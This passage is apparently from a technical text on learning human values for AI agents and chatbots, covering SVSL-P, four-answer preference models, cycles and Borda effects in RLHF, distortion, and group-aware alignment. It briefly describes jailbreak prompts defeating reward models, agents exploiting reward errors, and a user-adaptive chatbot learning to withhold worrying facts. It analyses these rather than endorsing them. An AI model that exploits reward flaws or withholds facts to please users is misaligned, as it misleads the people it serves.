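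The choice between these rewards matters when the car has to weigh safety against something else. Suppose an urgent delivery adds 0.5 points for driving at 40 and 1.5 for driving at 60. With the cruder safety reward, the car drives past the school at 60, because that scores 1.5 in total and driving at 20 scores only 1. With the finer reward, it drives at 40, which scores 1.3. A compromise between several values is seldom the best option for any one of them, so a value definition has to include accurate scores for mediocre behaviour.

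*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason not to learn definitions from good behaviour alone. The driver can also compare two clips that she would never have produced herself. If she says that 40 is safer than 60, the cruder reward no longer fits, although estimating how much safer takes more answers.

Comparisons still provide information only about behavior that appears in the clips. The utility function that Singh and colleagues fitted to comparisons failed on Proportional Force because no episode in the data had more than one violation.

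### One person's definitions and priorities

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of named values. The definition of a value $v$ is a reward $R_v$ for each action in each state, and a trajectory's score for that value is the total:

$$A_v(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} R_v(s,a)$$

A person's priorities are weights on these scores. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway route that uses much less fuel. She gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability.

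| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | **−5.4** |

She ranks time above fuel, and the city route is faster, but she takes the motorway because the fuel it saves makes up for the lost time. If she followed a strict order of values, she would have taken the city route.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that "twice as much" depends on the units, just as the delivery robot's choice did when the company recorded parcels in euros. If someone recorded fuel in units twice as large, the same weights would favour the city. A statement about priorities therefore makes sense only for a particular set of definitions, so the program learns the definitions first.

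The method learns the definitions of the values from experts, who say which of two trajectories does better on a single value, such as sustainability. It then infers a particular driver's weights from her trips. With two values, fixed definitions and weights that add up to 1, only one number remains unknown. If we assume she chose the motorway without error, her weight on efficiency must be below about 0.73. Without fixed definitions, inverse reinforcement learning has to infer both the weights and the meaning of efficiency from the same trips.

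The method used for one step does not restrict the method used for the other. For example, a city council could define sustainability through questionnaires and still infer residents' priorities from their journeys.

Learning values from people's choices brings back an old problem because it represents norms only through their effects. If illegal parking sometimes leads to a fine, this approach treats the fine as one possible result of parking there. A driver who parks across a wheelchair ramp when no wardens are around would then appear to have made an efficient choice, unless one of the listed values counts the blocked ramp against him. The thief in ShopWorld would also appear to have chosen sensibly.

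### Two kinds of question for a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to many people at once. It assumes that they largely agree on what the values mean but rank them differently. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, shows people pairs of trajectories and asks two kinds of question about each pair:

- Which trajectory does better on this value? People answer this separately for every value on the list.
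- Which trajectory do you prefer overall, given your own priorities?

In each case people can choose either trajectory or say that they are indifferent.

SVSL-P uses people's comparisons on single values to train a reward vector that everyone shares, with one neural network for each value. It learns priorities from their overall comparisons, looking for a small number of groups and giving each group, rather than each person, one set of positive weights that add up to 1. It models both kinds of comparison with the Bradley–Terry model.

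The difficulty is that the program needs to know the groups to estimate their weights, and needs the weights to tell who belongs in which group. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, which alternates between two steps:

1. Put each person in the group whose weights best reproduce that person's overall answers.
2. Adjust the reward vector and each group's weights so that they fit the answers better, then return to step 1.

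Suppose one group has weights of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on people, and a second group has 0.3 and 0.7. Someone says that helping two people is better than delivering three parcels. Under the first group's weights, helping scores 0.6 and delivering scores 2.1, which contradicts the person's answer. Under the second group's weights, the scores are 1.4 and 0.9, which match it, so the person joins that group. After enough people have moved, each group's weights shift towards its new members' answers, and some people may then fit better in another group.

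This procedure can settle on a poor grouping, so the program keeps several candidate groupings at the start and sometimes changes one at random. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. When answers about single values and answers about overall preferences call for different changes to the reward vector, the program gives priority to the answers about single values. It raises the penalty for errors on whichever value has fallen furthest below its best accuracy so far, as the constraint method described earlier raises the penalty for broken vases. Without this rule, the program could distort the meaning of safety to improve its predictions of overall preferences.

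Finally, the agent learns a policy that takes a set of weights as input, so entering a group's weights produces that group's policy. As in MORAL, the program keeps querying people about the agent's recent trajectories during training.

### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two small simulated tasks. In one, a firefighter has to put out a fire and rescue people from a building while respecting two values. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving lives no matter what. Stopping to assess the building, for example, can earn 1 point for professionalism and lose 0.5 for proximity. The 15 simulated firefighters were in five groups of three, and each group had different priorities.

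The other task was the car task, which had the values achievement, safety and comfort, and 28 simulated users with 14 sets of priorities. In both tasks, about 80% of the trajectories came from a policy that was nearly optimal for the user's priorities, and the rest came from random behaviour. The researchers held back half of each user's initial comparisons for testing.

The next table shows the share of these held-out comparisons that each method reproduced, averaged over ten runs. SVSL is the team's earlier method, which learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, with none added while the agent trains. The third column is a method by Ni Mu, Yao Luan and Qing-Shan Jia, which learns a reward vector from comparisons made under stated weights.

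| Comparisons about | SVSL | Mu, Luan and Jia | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall priorities | 0.915 | 0.922 | **0.968** |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | **0.967** |
| Firefighters: proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | **0.951** |
| Car: overall priorities | 0.771 | 0.890 | **0.908** |
| Car: achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | **0.886** |
| Car: safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | **0.883** |
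| Car: comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | **0.748** |

On the firefighters' priorities, SVSL-P made 32 errors per thousand comparisons, compared with 78 for the method by Mu, Luan and Jia. On the car users' priorities the improvement was smaller, from 110 to 92. The gains on single values come partly from the design, because only SVSL and SVSL-P receive answers about single values. SVSL-P still got a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong while predicting 91% of overall preferences correctly, so a good overall score does not show that a program has learned each value.

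The grouping is harder to judge. SVSL-P found four groups of firefighters in eight of ten runs and the correct five in the other two. It found four to six groups of car users, although there were 14 sets of priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often imply almost the same comparisons in these tasks. The two most similar groups that SVSL-P found disagreed on only about 5% of pairs, and SVSL still scored 0.915 with two groups of firefighters. The experiment has no baseline that puts everyone in one group, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from recognising that people differ.

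The study's strongest evidence concerns the questions asked during training. On the firefighters' priorities, SVSL was almost as accurate as the method by Mu, Luan and Jia, but it led to far worse policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured the most that any set of priorities would lose by using one of the groups' learned policies instead of the best policy available. This loss was 46.7 points for SVSL, 1.2 for Mu, Luan and Jia's method and 0.2 for SVSL-P. An episode has at most 50 steps, each worth between −1 and 1 point, so a loss of 46.7 suggests that the agent spent most of its time on useless actions. A reward can rank ordinary pairs of trajectories correctly and still be wrong about the unusual behaviour an agent discovers when maximising it. Questions about the agent's own behaviour can expose such errors.

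Answering this many questions would exhaust real people. With the paper's settings, the program asks 11 of the 15 firefighters about 300 pairs each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. Each firefighter would judge about 88,000 pairs and give three answers per pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their method demands less of people than Mu, Luan and Jia's because nobody has to judge trajectories by priorities they do not hold. That makes each question easier, but they acknowledge that real applications need fewer questions.

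### When people mean different things

The simulated people all shared one true reward vector, so the experiments assume agreement about what values mean and do not test it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that many fields, such as medicine, have near-consensus. This is less plausible for values such as fairness. In their work on single agents, they mention that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload, and these conflict whenever one person has done others a favour.

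Disagreement about what a value means can look like disagreement about priorities. Suppose the shared definition of helping includes carrying a bag for someone who never asked. The shopkeeper considers this interference, although she cares a great deal about helping people who do ask, so she prefers delivering a parcel to carrying the bag. If the program scores one act of help and one parcel as 1 point each, it estimates her weight on helping at below 0.5. A robot trained for her group would then deliver a parcel before helping someone who had called out to it, which is the opposite of what she wants.

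SVSL-P at least collects the answers that could reveal the mistake. When asked which trajectory helps more, the shopkeeper would say that the unrequested bag does not count. If many people contradicted the shared definition, its accuracy on helping would drop. The designer could then split the value, for example into "requested help" and "offered help", or learn separate definitions for different people, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest for future work. Overall preferences alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

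The simulations also did not test the assumption of linear priorities, because every simulated person's priorities were a weighted sum. The researchers chose the weights by finding which policies a weighted sum can select. The sample could not have included someone who prefers door C to both door A and door B, because no weights select that compromise. The Bradley–Terry model fits this person's two answers best with equal weights on parcels and people, which give each answer a probability of only 27%.

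The program could fit this person by changing the definitions, such as by making the tenth parcel worth less than the first. But that would require keeping a running count of parcels in the state, and it would change what a delivery is worth for everyone else. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose studying priorities that are nonlinear or depend on context. They have tried an earlier version of their framework on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

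### A fourth answer

SVSL-P has no suitable answer for people who find two trajectories incomparable. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that one trajectory is better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable to another. The researchers treat "incomparable" as evidence that the person's objectives conflict, and use it to learn what those objectives are.

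Their model gives each trajectory $d$ hidden scores, one for each objective. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ be the differences between two trajectories' scores. Each answer then has a strength:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{better}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d) \\
h_{\text{worse}} &= -\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d) \\
h_{\text{equal}} &= \alpha \\
h_{\text{incomparable}} &= \gamma \sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta
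\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of an answer is $e^h$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four answers. $\alpha$ reflects how readily the person calls things equal, and the offset $\beta$ reflects how readily they call things incomparable. $\mathrm{std}(\delta)$ measures how much the differences vary between objectives, and $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to that variation. With one objective and only the answers "better" and "worse", the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

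With two objectives, $\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta)$ is the gap between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Take $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and suppose one trajectory is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety. The strengths of "better" and "worse" are both 0, "equal" has 1, and "incomparable" has $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore

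$$\frac{e^{4.24}}{e^0 + e^0 + e^1 + e^{4.24}} \approx 0.94$$

If the trajectory is 3 points better on both objectives, the strengths are 3 for "better", −3 for "worse", 1 for "equal" and 0 for "incomparable", so the probability of "better" is about 0.84. The next table includes two more cases.

| Differences (speed, safety) | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | **0.84** | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
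| (3, −3) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | **0.94** |
| (0, 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.48** | 0.17 |
| (10, 1) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.70** |

The new model's main advantage is that it can distinguish (3, −3) from (0, 0), which a Bradley–Terry model that adds the two objectives cannot do because both pairs sum to zero.

The last row shows a fault in the model. A trajectory that is 10 points better on speed and 1 point better on safety dominates the other, so a sensible person would call it better. The model gives "incomparable" a higher probability because the standard deviation of the differences can be large even when they all point the same way. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, "better" is guaranteed to be more probable than "incomparable" for every dominant trajectory only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.71. With $\gamma = 0.7$, "better" has a probability of 0.73 in this case.

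A lower $\gamma$ also allows trade-offs. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a person is more likely to say "better" than "incomparable" once the gain on one objective is about six times the loss on the other. The exchange rate depends on the scale of the hidden scores, because the strength of "better" is their sum. The model therefore has something like weights, but they matter only when the conflict is mild enough.

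The settings become harder to reconcile as objectives are added. Gains on the other objectives can hide a large loss on one, so $\gamma$ has to be high enough to detect the conflict. With three objectives, $\gamma$ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, as in Schwartz's older list of ten values, no value of $\gamma$ both detects every large conflict and respects dominance.

### Why learning gets harder

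A learning problem is convex when its error, plotted against whatever the program adjusts, is shaped like a bowl. Researchers like convex problems because a program can start anywhere and reach the lowest point by moving downhill. The Bradley–Terry model is convex in this sense when the program adjusts the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of their four answers can be convex if it behaves sensibly with two or more objectives. A sensible model, by their definition, makes "incomparable" the most likely answer when the objectives conflict strongly, and "equal" the most likely when the differences vanish.

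The worked example shows why. Suppose someone answers "incomparable". Differences of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) fit this answer equally well, each with an error of 0.07, measured as the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the error is 1.74. If the error were bowl-shaped, its value halfway between two points could never be higher than the average of its values at those points. Here it forms a ridge, and a program that starts on the wrong side may never cross it.

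If the program finds the lowest point, the guaranteed limit on the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. If it stops at some other low point, the limit has an extra term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data will not remove this term. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues describe a way to find the lowest point by dividing the problem into many convex ones. They leave three objectives as an open problem.

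### What the answers can reveal

The program can learn the sum of a person's objectives, because the person's answers of "better" or "worse" depend on that sum. But it cannot fully separate the individual objectives, even with unlimited answers.

A strong conflict can produce the same choice probabilities as a mild conflict judged by a more sensitive person, one with a higher $\gamma$. For example, differences of (3, −3) with $\gamma = 1$ give the same four probabilities as (1.5, −1.5) with $\gamma = 2$. The designer therefore has to fix $\gamma$ in advance, and setting it too high makes the conflicts look smaller than they are.

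With two objectives, the program also cannot identify which is which. It may learn that a person cares about two conflicting things without learning that one of them is safety. A single labelled question, such as which of two trajectories is safer, could probably resolve this. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of differences give the same four probabilities. For example, differences of (2, −2, 0) and (2.31, −1.15, −1.15) have the same sum and spread, and they give identical probabilities. Yet the first set describes a conflict between two objectives with no change in the third, while the second describes a gain on one objective and losses on both others.

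Drago and colleagues work out what this means for the policies an agent learns. They assume that the hidden scores are weighted sums of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. The policy best for the plain sum of the objectives is always recoverable. With two objectives, weighting the learned rewards also produces policies that are optimal for some weighting of the true rewards, but it may miss those for extreme weightings. If the designer sets $\gamma$ to twice its correct value, the learned rewards cover only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75, so someone who wants 90% of the weight on safety may not find a suitable policy. With three objectives, full guarantees hold only for weights that are fairly close to equal, and with more than three, these guarantees become vacuous.

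These are mathematical results, illustrated with a small grid world. They assume that the designer knows how many objectives people have in mind and that people say "incomparable" because of a real conflict, though someone might also say it because the clip was unclear.

Psychologists have found some support for the link with conflict. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, but also a 1997 study by Ravi Dhar, which found that people put off choosing when the options are about equally attractive. A program that treated every refusal to choose as a conflict would misread some people, which is a good reason to offer "equal" as a separate answer.

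### Hidden weights or no ranking

Most methods that learn several objectives from comparisons assume that each answer depends on weights given to the objectives, but they differ in where those weights come from. Mu, Luan and Jia include the weights in the question, as does the standard version of LEMUR. Kalyan Cherukuri and Aarav Lala assume that each person applies unknown weights before choosing, and SVSL-P assumes that everyone in a group applies the same ones. Other researchers ask about one objective at a time, so their questions don't need weights.

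These approaches give a program information that the four answers cannot. Stated weights or labelled questions identify which objective is which, and inferred weights produce a definite policy. A method that accepts "incomparable" as an answer leaves a range of policies, and someone will have to choose one because the robot has to act.

A program without a fourth answer has to misrepresent anyone who cannot rank two options. For the person who could not rank Rusher and Helper, even when Rusher delivered an extra parcel, it might record "equal" both times. Both answers can be right only if the extra parcel is worth nothing. But Helper does better on people and vases, so if parcels are worth nothing, the two can tie only if people and vases are worth nothing too. To fit these answers, the program would have to give all three values zero weight, even though the person is torn between them.

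Leaving such answers out, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, avoids this conclusion but discards the most informative comparisons. If people rank only the pairs in which one trajectory dominates, every set of positive weights predicts their answers correctly, so their priorities can't be inferred from those answers. The program will still produce some weights, and the agent will act on them even though they aren't based on the person's priorities.

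How often this matters depends on how real people answer, which the studies of SVSL-P and the four-answer model do not establish. An experiment could try the extra parcel on people who call Rusher and Helper incomparable. If most then chose Rusher, hidden weights would describe them well enough. If they kept saying "incomparable" as more parcels were added, no single set of weights would fit their answers, although some might still settle on one after thinking it over.

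## One reward model for many people

Chatbots are the largest current application of learned rewards. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices, much as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices and ignores who made them, whereas SVSL-P sorts people into groups with different priorities.

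### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first person's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine their votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s.

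Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how such a cycle affects a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority implies a score difference of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The three differences around the cycle must add up to 0, but the majorities imply a total of 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, although none of the three people thinks the answers are equally good.

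Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows. Cycles may matter less in real votes than this implies. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the models' win rates was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and a share this high less than 1% of the time. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit. The evidence for cycles also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. These votes rank whole models across many questions, so they do not show how common cycles are among answers to a single contested question.

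### What a pooled score measures

Pooled scores can mislead even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst, but A's advantages are hard to notice. A might then beat B and C by 60% to 40% each, while B beats C by 88% to 12%. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A.

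Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where they prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. A wins 60% of comparisons against each rival, but B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so the model ranks B above A.

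Borda count is also an old voting rule, and voters can gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If we count each person's pairwise choices, B wins 7, A wins 6 and C wins 2, so B comes first. If the three who prefer A falsely rank C above B, A still wins 6, but C wins 5 and B only 4, so A comes first. People who compare answers for a chatbot could gain influence in the same way, by marking down the strongest rival to their favourite.

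Pooling can also erase a minority's strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, or leave it out. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and measure each student's satisfaction from 0 to 1.

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
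|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Mentions the grant | 0.9 | 1.0 | **0.92** |

Mentioning the grant gives higher average satisfaction, because it slightly bores most students but helps low-income students a great deal. But if every student picks the answer that suits them better, 80% of the choices are for leaving it out. The reward model then scores that answer 1.39 points higher, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. More data would not help, because the choices would be the same if low-income students barely cared about the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons. They also show that the ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average satisfaction when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same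 pattern for every answer.

The minority may do better if people choose less reliably. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to their satisfaction multiplied by $\beta$, where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices. With $\beta = 2$, high-income students choose almost at random, while 88% of low-income students choose the answer with the grant, so that answer gets 54% of all choices. With $\beta = 10$, it gets only 42%.

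*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses with a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the best average satisfaction that a single policy could achieve, divided by the average that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee if it serves everyone the same mix of answers and learns from one comparison per person:

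$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

This is about 1.3 for $\beta = 2$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$. In the worst case, even the best method might achieve only a fifth of the possible satisfaction when $\beta = 10$.

Maximising average satisfaction has its own difficulties. Someone has to decide that one student's 0.1 equals another's, a problem Harsanyi's theorem left open. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

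Their own remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which shows developers where people disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all of them preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, one version of their model preferred the harmful answer for 13%. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The developer decides how cautious the scoring should be.

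### Why a more detailed model may not help

A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it, so two answers with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues divide the model's avoidable error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from failing to distinguish answers that people treat differently. Agreement cost comes from disagreements that the model can detect but no single score can represent.

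In their example, the answers A, B and C form the cycle described above, but a coarse embedding does not distinguish A from C. The model therefore has to predict an even split between those two, although two thirds of people prefer C. A finer embedding distinguishes all three answers, but the model then has to fit the whole cycle, which no set of scores can do. Dong and colleagues show that finer embeddings reduce the first part of the error and tend to increase the second. The same trade-off applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

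In experiments with simulated preferences and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate detail. The rise in error with finer embeddings probably comes from imperfect fitting. A model with a finer embedding can always reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its best possible fit is at least as good. More importantly, better embeddings cannot remove the error caused by disagreement.

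### Separate scores and merged models

Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each value. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method described in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), uses one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It combines them with the kind of automatically adjusted penalty discussed earlier, so the developer sets the trade-off by choosing a limit on harm.

Other methods let users choose the weights. Vamplew and colleagues describe a language model that takes the weights as an input, so one model can write summaries for people with different priorities. They also describe a system that balances 19 objectives. However, users can weight only the scores the developer provides, and these scores require data on more than people's overall preferences. The PRISM dataset, for example, records how people rate answers on qualities such as factuality and safety, and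 how important each quality is to them. But it is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

Merging reduces the training needed to offer many trade-offs. The developer trains one copy of the language model for each value and then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine what each copy does. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and training for helpfulness raises it to 0.60 while training for harmlessness lowers it to 0.46. With equal weights, the merged model gets 0.53. Either the developer or the user can later set a different trade-off by changing the weights in the average, without more training.

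The example also shows how values can interfere with each other. Harmlessness training lowered the parameter, but the parameter is higher in the merged model than in the original. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to reduce such interference by training the values one after another and penalizing statistical dependence between the changes for each new value and those for earlier ones.

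Xu and colleagues also drop the usual requirement that the weights sum to 1, so the merged model can include both sets of changes in full. They then test many combinations and keep those that are Pareto-optimal among them. They report better trade-offs than competing methods on standard datasets. But the first value is trained without the penalty, so the developer's choice of order may affect the result. The weights are also hard to interpret, because a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness model's parameters does not mean that helpfulness counts for 70% of the decision.

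### Protecting the worst-off group

The max-min rule, discussed earlier for objectives, can also apply to groups of people. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that trains a reward model for each group and then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups. In the student example, the worst-off group gets 0 if the chatbot leaves out the grant and 0.9 if it mentions the grant, so the chatbot mentions it.

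Here a stated rule sets the trade-off, but the developer chooses the rule, defines the groups and decides how to compare their scores. Max-min also works poorly when a minority supplies few comparisons, because the reward model for that group is inaccurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* tries to fix this by learning features that all groups share, so that the majority's comparisons also help train the minority's reward model.

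*Projection Optimization* (2025) covers a wider family of rules, with max-min as an extreme case. Each group can state which combinations of scores it would accept. One rule seeks the policy closest to the score combinations that every group accepts. Another minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from each group's acceptable set, so someone still has to set the groups' weights. With equal weights, missing two groups' targets by 2 points each gives a lower total ($2^2 + 2^2 = 8$) than missing one group's target by 3 and meeting the other's ($3^2 = 9$).

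### Preference models that allow cycles

A model that scores pairs of answers, instead of single answers, can represent a cycle. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use one that, in its simplest form, places each answer on a circle. The probability that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

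where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the answers' angles and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preferences. If A, B and C are evenly spaced in the right order and $\lambda = 0.8$, the model gives each of the three majorities its correct probability of two thirds.

Umer and colleagues use three such circles, meant to capture different aspects of quality, such as accuracy and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight answers. The program scores each answer relative to the others on each circle, puts the three results on a common scale and combines them into a training signal. If one aspect starts to dominate, the program reduces its weight.

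On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, the method won 56.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, while the same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward won 41.9%. Another language model judged the quality of the answers, so the test did not measure whether the chatbot is fair to people who disagree. Umer and colleagues also changed several things at once, so the improvement may have little to do with cycles.

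Modeling the cycle also does not settle which answer to give, since each answer wins one comparison and loses one. Nash learning from human feedback, another method that works with pairwise preferences, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. For the cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the student example, if choices are reliable, its answer never mentions the grant, because 80% of students prefer the other answer. Allowing cycles therefore does little for a minority that loses every vote, because the majority sets the trade-off.

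### Different answers for different people

Brodkey and colleagues avoid some of these conflicts by giving different groups different answers. Suppose half the users get a satisfaction of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Using the same mix of answers for everyone gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can give everyone their preferred answer and raise the average to 1.

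People often belong to several groups at once, such as students, parents and Spanish speakers. Training a separate model for every combination would require too much data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a mix of answers for each group. It combines the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, no fixed mix of answers would have much advantage over the resulting policy within any group. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many total comparisons as one that makes up 10%.

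They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so the group got roughly 93% of the satisfaction its own best mix would provide, instead of 78%. The developer chooses the groups in advance, and the comparisons determine the trade-offs within each group, so a minority inside a group can still lose out. If people's groups are unrelated to their preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

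Grouping users may be too crude, so Harland, Vamplew and colleagues propose adapting to each user (*Adaptive Alignment*, 2024). The agent learns policies for many trade-offs and starts with a default. It watches the user's reactions, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, and switches to another policy if the user seems displeased. This gives the user control without asking for explicit feedback, but the agent may misread the reactions. Harland and colleagues present the idea without experiments. They acknowledge that the agent corrects itself only after behaving badly, so it may also need to explain itself and repair any harm.

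### Adapt, compromise or hold firm?

The strongest argument for adapting to each user is that many answers affect almost nobody else. If one person wants blunt advice and another wants gentle advice, a compromise needlessly serves both worse. Harland and colleagues add that no system can know a new user's preferences perfectly, so some adjustment will always be necessary. But people do not always welcome what they need to hear, so a chatbot that changes its behaviour whenever a user frowns could learn to withhold a worrying medical fact. It could also help one user harm someone else, whose reactions it never observes.

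Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. The delivery robot cannot follow both the shopkeeper's priorities and the neighbour's when the two share a street. The best argument for an agreed compromise is that it gives each a say and gives whoever loses a reason to accept the result. Vamplew and colleagues suggest letting the people affected choose among Pareto-optimal policies by consultation or a vote. They admit that this would take time and have the known problems of voting. A compromise can also be unjust, since a majority may agree to ignore a minority's basic interests.

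This gives some people a reason to want certain values fixed for everyone, whatever users or majorities prefer. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give another argument, using a model of agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. If the weights are fixed, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, as in the civility game. If the agent instead learns the trade-off from experience, later training can undo what it learned.

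Suppose an agent counts how often following a rule and breaking it have each earned a reward, starting from one imaginary case of each, and chooses between them in proportion to the counts. After 100 cases in which people rewarded following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Ten more cases that reward only the task raise this to about 10%, although it would take 100 to make the two choices equally likely. Under a firm prohibition, the agent would never break the rule. Brennan and colleagues conclude that prohibitions make sense when a single violation could be disastrous, but warn that a mistaken prohibition is also harmful because the agent cannot learn that the prohibition is wrong.

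These positions suit different kinds of decision, so a system could combine them, with firm limits on serious harm, agreed rules for shared spaces and personal settings for the rest. People would still disagree about which position should apply to a given decision, and at present the developer usually decides. For example, if a chatbot advises a teenager about leaving home, a parent might regard the advice as a family matter, the teenager might call it private, and a child-protection worker might want the same safeguards for every child.
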